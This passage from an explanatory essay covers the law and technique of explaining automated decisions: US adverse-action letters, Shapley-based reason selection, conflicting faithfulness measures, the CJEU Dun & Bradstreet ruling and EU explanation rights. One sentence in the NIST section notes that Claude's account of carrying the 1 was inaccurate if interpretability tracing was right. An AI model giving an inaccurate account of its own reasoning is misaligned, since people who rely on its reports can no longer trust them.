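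Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the "principal reasons". Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. These are the main points about reasons in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".
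- If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
- It need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
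- It can give any number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help her.

These rules make a technical demand because lenders must give the actual reasons for a denial, not just plausible ones. For example, if an applicant passes the scoring model and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment, even if the model scored the same factors. But the applicant learns very little about the model, because a lender can comply with four phrases and no numbers.

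If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give her the score and a second list, of up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. According to CFPB comments, this list doesn't replace the lender's own reasons. The two lists can differ and both be correct, because one explains the credit score and the other explains the lender's decision.

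### Deterring discrimination and helping applicants

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega trace two purposes of the letter to the debates that led to the law. One is to deter discrimination. A 1976 Senate report argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their decisions. The other is to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct mistakes.

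Both purposes depend on the stated reasons being accurate. The duty to explain would not deter discrimination if a lender could reject an applicant for her race and write "insufficient income". An applicant rejected because her credit file wrongly shows a missed payment is unlikely to check the file if the letter gives a different reason.

But these purposes sometimes require different reasons. Someone looking for discrimination wants to know about any factor that mattered, including ones the applicant can't change. The applicant may find it more useful to know about a factor that mattered less but that she can change or dispute. A letter has room for about four reasons, so the lender may have to choose which of these to include.

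The letter is also a limited check on discrimination. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment showed that an explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still hide the model's use of race and gender. A lender has some of the same freedom to hide this, because it can choose among several acceptable methods for selecting the few reasons it gives. The applicant sees only her own letter, so she can't compare it with those sent to others.

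### Withdrawn guidance and a new rule

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), lenders that used complex algorithms, including machine learning, had the same duty to explain a credit denial as other lenders. They could not excuse themselves by saying that they didn't understand their own models well enough.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how specific the reasons must be. It warned lenders using the agency's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons, not to tick the closest one when the real reason was missing. If an algorithm rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believed that her profession predicted her income. If a lender cut a customer's limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would not be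 enough, and the lender would probably have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The practical effect is limited, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own. They mostly applied Regulation B and its official comments, which remain in force. Those comments still require lenders to give factors they actually scored, and they also rule out ticking merely the closest reason on the form. The withdrawal does remove the agency's view on harder cases, such as denials based on the applicant's profession. A lender can now argue more easily that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough in such a case, though a court might disagree. The consumer law organisation NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on how they can still use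 the withdrawn documents in court.

In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B itself. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July 2026, covers disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not cover notices, and Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that it left the duty to give reasons in place.

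The change to disparate impact still affects what someone could do with a letter. Under the new rule, the CFPB recognises only *disparate treatment* as discrimination under the Act, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It no longer recognises *disparate impact*, where a policy that applies to everyone harms a protected group, even if the lender intends no harm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

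According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty to explain was always aimed mainly at disparate treatment, so its main target remains. But a letter that cited an applicant's profession could once have helped her argue that this factor harms one group more than another, and that argument is now weaker.

### How a bank can calculate the reasons

Selecting reasons is easy with a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The official comments describe two methods. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

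A neural network has no separate points for each factor, and the effect of one factor may depend on another. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method for such models. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It has four steps:

1. Group inputs that measure nearly the same thing into one factor. Three inputs about late payments, for example, become "missed payments".
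2. Choose a reference applicant, real or imaginary, whom the model would approve.
3. Start with the reference applicant's values and switch them to the rejected applicant's values, one factor at a time. Record how much each switch raises the predicted risk. Repeat this for every possible order of switching and average the results for each factor.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The order of switching matters when factors interact. If a short credit history hurts only people who owe a lot, switching it first may change nothing, while switching it after the debt may change a lot. Averaging over all orders avoids choosing arbitrarily between these results.

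Nair and colleagues measure risk in *log-odds*. If the model gives a probability $p$ that the applicant will default, the log-odds are $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% corresponds to 0, and higher values mean more risk. With two factors, where $D$ marks the declined applicant's values and $A$ the approved reference's, the contribution of the first factor is

$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\big] + \big[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\big]\Big\}$$

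The first bracket is the effect of switching factor 1 after factor 2, and the second is its effect when factor 1 goes first. For a set $K$ of any number of factors, the contribution of factor $k$ is

$$E_k = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{k\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $f(S)$ is the log-odds for an applicant with the declined applicant's values for the factors in $S$ and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ switch before $k$.

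The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this formula in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. The version with a single reference applicant is called *baseline Shapley*. It needs only the model's outputs, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference in log-odds between the two applicants. With ten factors, it requires running the model on 1,024 combinations of values. Nair and colleagues consider it practical for up to about 20 factors, or roughly a million combinations.

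They tested the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. A neural network predicted defaults from ten inputs, and the imaginary bank rejected anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. The reference applicant's risk was 1.6%. These are the contributions for two rejected applicants, with each factor's share of the total difference:

| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
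|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Missed payments | 0 (0%) | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 (0%) |
| Balances owed | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilization | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

*Utilization* is the share of available credit that a person uses, and an *inquiry* is a lender's request to see someone's credit history. The first applicant's letter would list her short credit history and her inquiries as reasons, and the second applicant's would list missed payments and a short credit history.

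### Grouping the inputs

Nair and colleagues switch closely related inputs together, as a group, because switching them separately can describe people who could not exist. The second applicant had late accounts in the past six months and in the past year, while the reference applicant had none. Switching only one of these inputs can create someone with late accounts in the past six months but none in the past year. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's prediction for such a person is unreliable.

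The choice of groups affects the calculated contributions, even for inputs left ungrouped. For the second applicant, the age of her credit history accounted for 26.5% of the difference before the other inputs were grouped and 30.2% afterwards. The separate contributions of the three inputs about missed payments summed to 4.546, but as a group they received 4.476.

These differences are small here and would not change the letter. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that a lender generally can't find the contribution of a group of variables by adding up their individual contributions. A large group contribution also doesn't establish which variable to name. If credit cards count against someone, the cause might be high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, and she would address each differently.

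### Choosing the reference applicant

The contributions explain a difference between the applicant and a reference person, so they depend on the choice of reference. Nair and colleagues mention several options. The reference could have very good or middling values for every input, or it could be the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant, or the nearest such point she could reach by changing only some of the factors. The procedure works with any of these, and their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each input.

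That reference applicant was far below the approval line of 25% risk, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The first applicant was at −0.88, so she missed approval by only 0.22. The reference applicant was at −4.12, so the letter's reasons account for a difference of 3.24, more than 14 times her shortfall.

Her short credit history accounts for most of that larger difference, but she may not have needed a longer one to get a credit card. Inquiries contributed 1.17 on average, about five times as much as she needed. She could probably have got the card if she had no inquiries, although this average is not exactly what she would have gained. Having no inquiries would also be easier than lengthening her credit history, which takes years, because the inputs counted only inquiries from the past 12 or 24 months.

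Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender rejected the application, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how she fell short of the standard, not how she differs from an excellent customer. One of the two methods in the official comments also compares her with people who only just passed. The other compares her with all applicants, so the regulation permits a more distant comparison even if a closer one would better serve the letter's purpose.

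A close reference has practical drawbacks too. Nair and colleagues point out that the approval line is itself estimated from data, and that a bank would find it hard to explain to customers why it compared each of them with someone different. Many lending models use decision trees, which divide applicants into boxes and give everyone in a box the same score. Two nearly identical people on either side of a boundary can receive quite different scores. Nair and colleagues think that nobody could justify such a decision to an applicant, and they recommend models whose scores change smoothly.

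The contributions add up exactly for every reference, so this property doesn't help a lender choose one. The paper on gradient-boosted models makes the same point and suggests that a lender could average over several reference applicants. The lender would still have to decide which applicants to include and how much weight to give each.

### A letter that leaves out the best advice

Even with a suitable reference, the procedure can omit the factor that an applicant would most benefit from correcting. Shanklin and colleagues show this with an invented applicant who has a short credit history, high utilization, missed payments and many inquiries. The missed payments add 3 to her log-odds and the inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the rest of her application. The short history and high utilization add 4, but only when they occur together. Her total log-odds are therefore 9.5 higher than the reference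 applicant's.

To calculate the contribution of her short history, consider when it switches. If it switches before utilization, the log-odds stay the same. If it switches after utilization, they rise by 4. Each happens in half of all orders, so the average is 2. The same calculation gives 2 for utilization:

| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
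| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would therefore name missed payments and inquiries. But she would gain more from correcting either of the other two factors than from correcting either one in the letter, since correcting one of the other two would remove their whole joint effect of 4.

Suppose she needs to lower her log-odds by 3.5 to get the loan. Paying off some of her card debt could be enough, but the letter doesn't mention it. If her utilization is high only because of an error in her credit file, the letter gives her no reason to look for the error. The letter is still useful, since correcting both of its factors would lower her log-odds by 5.5, but correcting utilization and missed payments would lower them by 7.

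Both columns of the table accurately describe the model's input-output behaviour. The first shows how much each factor contributes to the difference between two applicants, and the second shows what would happen if one thing about her changed.

Basing the letter on the second column has its own problems. For this applicant, the top two reasons would be short history and high utilization. Once she had corrected one, correcting the other would gain her nothing, so correcting both would gain her only 4, less than the 5.5 from the original letter's reasons.

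Ranking factors by their individual effects does worse if the model adds 4 when *either* factor is bad, instead of only when both are. Correcting one factor changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. Both factors would get 0 in the second column, and the letter would omit the largest penalty in her application. Baseline Shapley would still give each factor 2. This is why Shanklin and colleagues don't propose this method instead.

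### Three measures of faithfulness

A lender might hope to choose between explanations by testing which is most faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues compare three well-known measures of faithfulness. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score in favour of its output, here the log-odds of rejection.

*Infidelity* applies to explanations that give every factor a number. It measures how badly those numbers predict what happens when the input changes:

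$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a change to the input, $\phi$ contains the explanation's numbers, and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the fall in the score that these numbers predict. The formula subtracts the actual fall from the predicted one, squares the difference and averages over many changes, so lower values are better.

The other two measures apply to a set $R$ of factors that the explanation picks out, such as the two with the highest numbers. *Sufficiency* tests whether those factors are enough to produce the score by themselves:

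$$\mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

In $x^{R}$, only the factors in $R$ keep their values. If the score hardly falls, they were nearly enough, so low values are better. *Comprehensiveness* tests how much the score depends on them:

$$\mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

In $x^{\setminus R}$, the factors in $R$ lose their values. A large fall means that the model relied on those factors, so a larger fall is better.

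The three tests give conflicting results for the applicant with the joint penalty, though all of them seem reasonable ways to check whether an explanation is true of the model. The table compares three explanations of her rejection. The first uses the effect of correcting each factor alone, and the second uses the baseline Shapley contributions. The third switches the factors in only one order, with history before utilization, so utilization gets the whole joint effect. Removing a factor means replacing its value with the reference applicant's, and the infidelity test removes one factor at a time.

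| Numbers for history, utilization, missed payments, inquiries | Two highest | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | History, utilization | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | Missed payments, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 0, 4, 3, 2.5 | Utilization, missed payments | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |

Each explanation does best on a different measure. The first is perfect on infidelity, because its numbers are exactly the falls that the test measures. The second does best on sufficiency, because missed payments and inquiries raise the score on their own. The third does best on comprehensiveness, because removing utilization also removes the joint effect. The joint effect also counts against the third explanation on sufficiency, because high utilization has no effect on someone with a long credit history.

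Shanklin and colleagues prove with a different example that this can happen to any two of the three measures. Their model has four inputs, and adding an input never lowers the score, so the result doesn't depend on a strangely behaved model.

Even a single measure can rank the explanations differently depending on how the test is set up. If the infidelity test removes every possible group of one, two or three factors, instead of one factor at a time, and weights all 14 groups equally, the first explanation scores 3.4, the second 2.3 and the third 4.6. Baseline Shapley now ranks best, although the model, the applicant and the formula are the same.

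### What the purpose of the letter can settle

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures disagree because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of factors leaves that claim unclear. A letter that lists missed payments and inquiries could mean that the decision depended on them, that they would have been enough to cause it, or that they contributed most to it. Someone has to choose which of these the letter means before anyone can test whether it is true. The researchers argue that the letter's form, its purposes and the rules about its content should guide that choice.

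To make the decision visible, they break each measure down into three choices: which changes to the input to test, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in this way, then do the same for the Wells Fargo procedure. For a letter $N$ with $k$ reasons, they calculate the correlation

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

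where $D$ is a group of factors that lose their values. The first term is how far the score falls, and the second is the share of the letter's reasons that are in the group. A letter scores well if the score tends to fall further when more of its reasons are removed. With suitable weights for the groups, this ranks all letters of the same length exactly as baseline Shapley does. So the bank's method of choosing reasons contains a definition of a faithful letter, and people can ask whether it is the right one.

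They can defend part of it, such as a reference close to the approval line, by appealing to the letter's purpose. The treatment of joint effects is harder to defend. Dividing the 4 between history and utilization avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. But the regulation doesn't define the phrase that way or require lenders to report shares. The letter's educational purpose favours pointing out whatever would most improve the application. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open and defer the choices about the model's response and the combination of results to future work.

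The other purpose gives a further reason for doubt. Suppose the joint penalty applied to women with high utilization instead of people with short histories. Baseline Shapley would give the applicant's sex a contribution of 2, and a letter with two reasons would again name missed payments and inquiries. The lender would have treated her worse because she is a woman, and the letter would omit this but still pass a test of faithfulness based on shares. A modern lender is unlikely to give its model an applicant's sex, but an input closely correlated with sex could have the same effect.

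Letting a lender settle such questions alone would be risky, because it could pick whichever definition makes its letters look best. Shanklin and colleagues ask those who evaluate explanations to publish the definition they used and their reasons for choosing it. This would greatly help an auditor, who could recalculate every contribution and check the letter if she had the model, the reference applicant and the groups of factors. If she had only the model, she couldn't tell whether an unexpected reason was an error or the result of a different reference. The official comments don't require a lender to include the reference or the groups in the letter, and the applicant doesn't have access to the model anyway.

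All the measures here use only the model's outputs, so an auditor who wanted to know about its internals would need other methods. Baseline Shapley, like SHAP, can't tell the two warehouse models apart. The official comments require reasons that describe factors "actually considered or scored". This could be read to include an input like career length in model B, which the model uses but which doesn't affect the result, though it would be odd to call such an input a principal reason.

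Lenders can also buy software that selects reasons for them. Upstart, Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI have published descriptions of such tools, but Shanklin and colleagues chose the Wells Fargo procedure for their case study because it is described in more detail. They note that the research organisation FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested tools of this kind in 2023 and used different criteria to assess the reasons. If the criteria disagree as sharply as they do for the applicant with the joint penalty, the same letters could score well on one and badly on another. A lender comparing tools would need to know whether a high score means that the letters divide responsibility correctly or that they point applicants to the most useful correction.

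## The right to an explanation in European law and official guidance

US lenders have to give reasons for credit denials, but European law lets people demand an explanation of many other kinds of automated decision. The main source of this right is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

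Scholars argued for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, and recitals, the introductory paragraphs of EU laws, create no rights by themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that people could demand only general information about how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the right more broadly in 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

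### CK and her two credit ratings

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer, identified as CK, whom an Austrian mobile operator turned down because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had supplied it. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that its trade secrets exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

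The company had told CK her score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient because it did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the company told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough.

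CK challenged this refusal before Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula for calculating the score
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value (for instance, whether everyone in their thirties counts the same)

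The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

She had good reason to check. The Vienna court noticed that the score and other information the company had sent her showed very good credit standing. But the assessment that led to the refusal treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. "Equal weighting" may have accurately described the score she received, but the refusal was apparently based on a different one.

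The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful". It also asked whether CK must receive enough information to establish that the decision was based on what the company had told her. It warned that companies could otherwise supply false information, which would make the right useless.

### Whose decision was it?

The CJEU first had to decide a similar case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The right to an explanation under the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency could argue that it only calculates a number and that the bank or phone company makes the decision. The duty to explain could then fall on the bank, which may not know how the agency calculated the number, while the agency would have no duty to tell the rejected customer.

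In December 2023, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to begin, carry out or end a contract. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the ruling left open how much agencies have to tell people about the logic of their scores.

### What the explanation must contain

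The CJEU answered that question on 27 February 2025, holding that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. This is a technical demand that a company could not meet with a plausible account of how credit agencies usually score people, or with a true account of some other score. The Court added that if Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK one result and the phone operator another, it also had to explain why they differed.

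The words "procedure" and "principles" come from comparing translations of the GDPR. "Logic" can mean many things, but the Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish version a word for "principles". Neither word makes clear how much of a model's internals the explanation should cover. In the hiring example, "the model deducts points for time out of work" is a fair statement of principle for both warehouse models. But model B also uses the length of the applicant's career in its calculation, even though this cancels out and never affects her score.

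The judgment offers some support for telling her that model B uses career length in its calculation, because the explanation must enable people to understand which of their personal data the company used. Taken literally, this requirement goes beyond the model's input-output behaviour. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how their data "have been used", but it is an unofficial summary that does not bind the Court.

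The explanation must also be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". This is a social demand, because CK has a psychological need to make sense of the refusal, and the same text might be clear to a statistician but useless to her. The Court also found support for this requirement in the translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word suggests usefulness, the Romanian word relevance and the Spanish word importance, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another.

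CK also needs an explanation to exercise her legal rights. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to state their view of an automated decision, contest it and have a human intervene. According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision effectively, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it. The technical requirement matters because it serves this social purpose. If CK contested the "equal weighting" of her data, she would waste her effort challenging a calculation that had found her creditworthy.

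### Why the formula alone is not enough

The Vienna court's expert had listed the formula among the things the company must disclose. The CJEU held that merely communicating a complex formula, such as an algorithm, would not meet the requirements, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

So a faithful account can fail the legal test for social reasons. The Court did not forbid companies to disclose a formula along with an explanation, and a short formula might be intelligible. The formula for warehouse model A fits on one line, and an applicant could check it by subtraction. But a company with a large neural network can't satisfy the law by sending the network's weights, and the Court held that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

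The Court of Justice also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told CK to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

The Court made this suggestion cautiously, saying only that such information could be transparent and intelligible enough and leaving the assessment to the Vienna court. It did not say that a counterfactual by itself describes "the procedure and principles actually applied". The two warehouse models show why this could matter, since every counterfactual that is true of one is also true of the other. A company that sent only a counterfactual would have a good case that its explanation was intelligible, but a weaker case that it described the procedure.

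A counterfactual might also be useful to CK in a different way than to the warehouse applicant. If the phone operator would have accepted a man of the same age at the same address, knowing this would not help her improve her score, but it could be strong evidence of discrimination. If the company told her only that she would have been accepted at a different address, that would be true but much less useful. The judgment does not specify which changes a company must report when several would have led to a different result.

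### Who can check the explanation?

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to determine that the explanation is accurate, but the CJEU did not answer directly. It pointed out that a more general right of access lets her check whether her personal data are correct. This would reveal a wrong date of birth, but not whether the company had used her date of birth in the way it claimed.

CK therefore has a right to a true explanation, but no clear right to what she would need to test it. A data protection authority can test an explanation more easily, because it can require a company to hand over all the information the authority needs for its work. CK could complain to the authority if she suspected that an explanation was false, but she would first need some reason for suspicion. She had one because the score contradicted the refusal, but a false explanation that fitted the refusal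 would have been much harder to detect.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secrets, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see.

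This procedure can separate the two demands. An official might see the formula while CK receives only a short description that the official has approved. She would have to trust the official to notice if the two didn't match. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority should verify the explanation as well as the claim of secrecy, but on this point the Court mentioned only the weighing of interests. An authority that compared two versions of an explanation solely to protect a secret could miss that both were false.

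### Enforcement since the judgment

National courts soon began to apply the ruling. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that complied with the ruling. In November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

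The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for breaking the ban on fully automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and for giving drivers less information about those decisions than Article 13 requires. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

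Article 13 uses the same phrase, "meaningful information", as the provision CK relied on, but it requires companies to provide this information when they collect personal data, whether or not anyone asks. The authority did not say how much of the fine was for each violation, so the total does not show how severely it would punish a bad explanation. The French regulator's account, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), concentrates on the complete absence of human intervention, which better information would not have fixed. Uber has stopped both violations and appealed against the fine.

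The Dutch authority also published draft guidance on explanations on 21 April 2026. The draft covers their content, timing and presentation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). It would require two forms of explanation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). PPC Land adds that it discusses the boundary between general and specific explanations, which was central to the old dispute over the GDPR. For example, a driver may know in general that low ratings count against him and still need to know which ratings led to his deactivation.

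People also cannot use rights they don't know about. In a survey the authority published the same month, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The change is part of a broader proposal on digital law, separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

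### Three European provisions

The EU has since added two more rights to an explanation, one for credit and one for high-risk AI systems. The essay *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) sets out the wording of all three. The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a *deployer* and the one that developed it a *provider*.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
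|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Who explains | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The lender | The deployer |
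| What the person can ask for | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", its significance and its expected consequences | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, or arguably 2 December 2027 |

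The provisions differ most when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a loan officer carefully considers a model's score and the rest of the file before rejecting an application. The GDPR right probably does not apply, since the decision was not solely automated. The credit directive still applies because the assessment involved automated processing. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski emphasises this difference between "solely" and "involves", according to SmarterArticles.

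The directive also makes the explanation part of a right to human intervention. A consumer can ask the lender to explain the assessment, listen to her view and review the decision. This suits someone who wants to appeal, because the person who explains the decision may also be able to change it. But the directive would probably not have covered CK, because a contract for phone service paid for month by month is generally not a credit agreement under its terms.

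Article 86 covers many decisions outside lending. Annex III, a list of uses the AI Act treats as high-risk, includes recruitment, so the warehouse company might have to explain a rejection even if a recruiter made the final choice. A person has this right only if she considers the decision's effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions that the GDPR and the credit directive do not cover.

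Its wording is also the least technical of the three. The company must explain the "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", which depends on how the company used the model as well as on the model itself. The company could describe that role accurately by telling an applicant, "The recruiter saw your score of 54 and did not interview anyone below 60", without explaining how the model calculated 54. The applicant could argue that "the main elements of the decision" include the reasons for her score, particularly if the recruiter considered nothing else. But unlike the other two provisions, the article does not mention the logic of the system.

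### When does Article 86 apply?

The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain because of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to two law firm publications, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas) and *Digital Omnibus AI* (SRD Rechtsanwälte), the new date for Annex III systems, 2 December 2027, applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the postponement covers only those sections, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

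Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, but the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that it has nothing to explain until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that delaying the duties of the companies that build and use these systems doesn't delay her right to an explanation. The company's reading is not absurd, but hers fits the structure of the Act better.

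### Guidance that separates the demands

European law combines in a single right the requirements that an explanation be true, clear and useful for an appeal. Some official guidance treats these requirements separately, which makes it easier to identify what a particular explanation lacks.

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) did this in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their principles are voluntary:

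- *Explanation*: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the people it is intended for can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system gave the output, or how the system works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

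An explanation can satisfy the first principle without being clear or correct. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was meaningful, but it was inaccurate if the tracing was right. Almost no one would find a printout of a neural network's weights meaningful, though it would be accurate. In European law, by contrast, "meaningful" covers both the intelligibility and value of the information, and the CJEU had to add that the explanation must describe what was "actually applied".

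NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A system can give a wrong answer with an accurate explanation of how it was reached, and that explanation could be very useful for an appeal. A statement based on the principle about knowledge limits, such as "We have too few records like yours for this score to be reliable," may be more informative to a rejected applicant than a list of factors.

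In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute approached the problem from the recipient's side. Their guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), distinguishes six types of explanation:

| Type | What it tells the person affected | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in accessible language | Both |
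| Data | What data the organisation used for the decision, and how | Technical |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Social |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated the person equitably | Social, though the answer needs technical evidence |
| Safety and performance | What the organisation did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure | Social, though the answer needs technical evidence |
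| Impact | How the organisation considered and monitored effects on people and society | Social |

(The last column is not part of the guidance.) The rejected warehouse applicant can use these types to ask a more precise question. The company's account of the arithmetic would cover data and rationale, and the name of the head of recruitment and the 30-day appeal period would cover responsibility. The guidance encourages organisations to decide which types matter most in their setting. For example, someone who needs urgent medical treatment may care more about the safety of a diagnostic system than about its reasoning.

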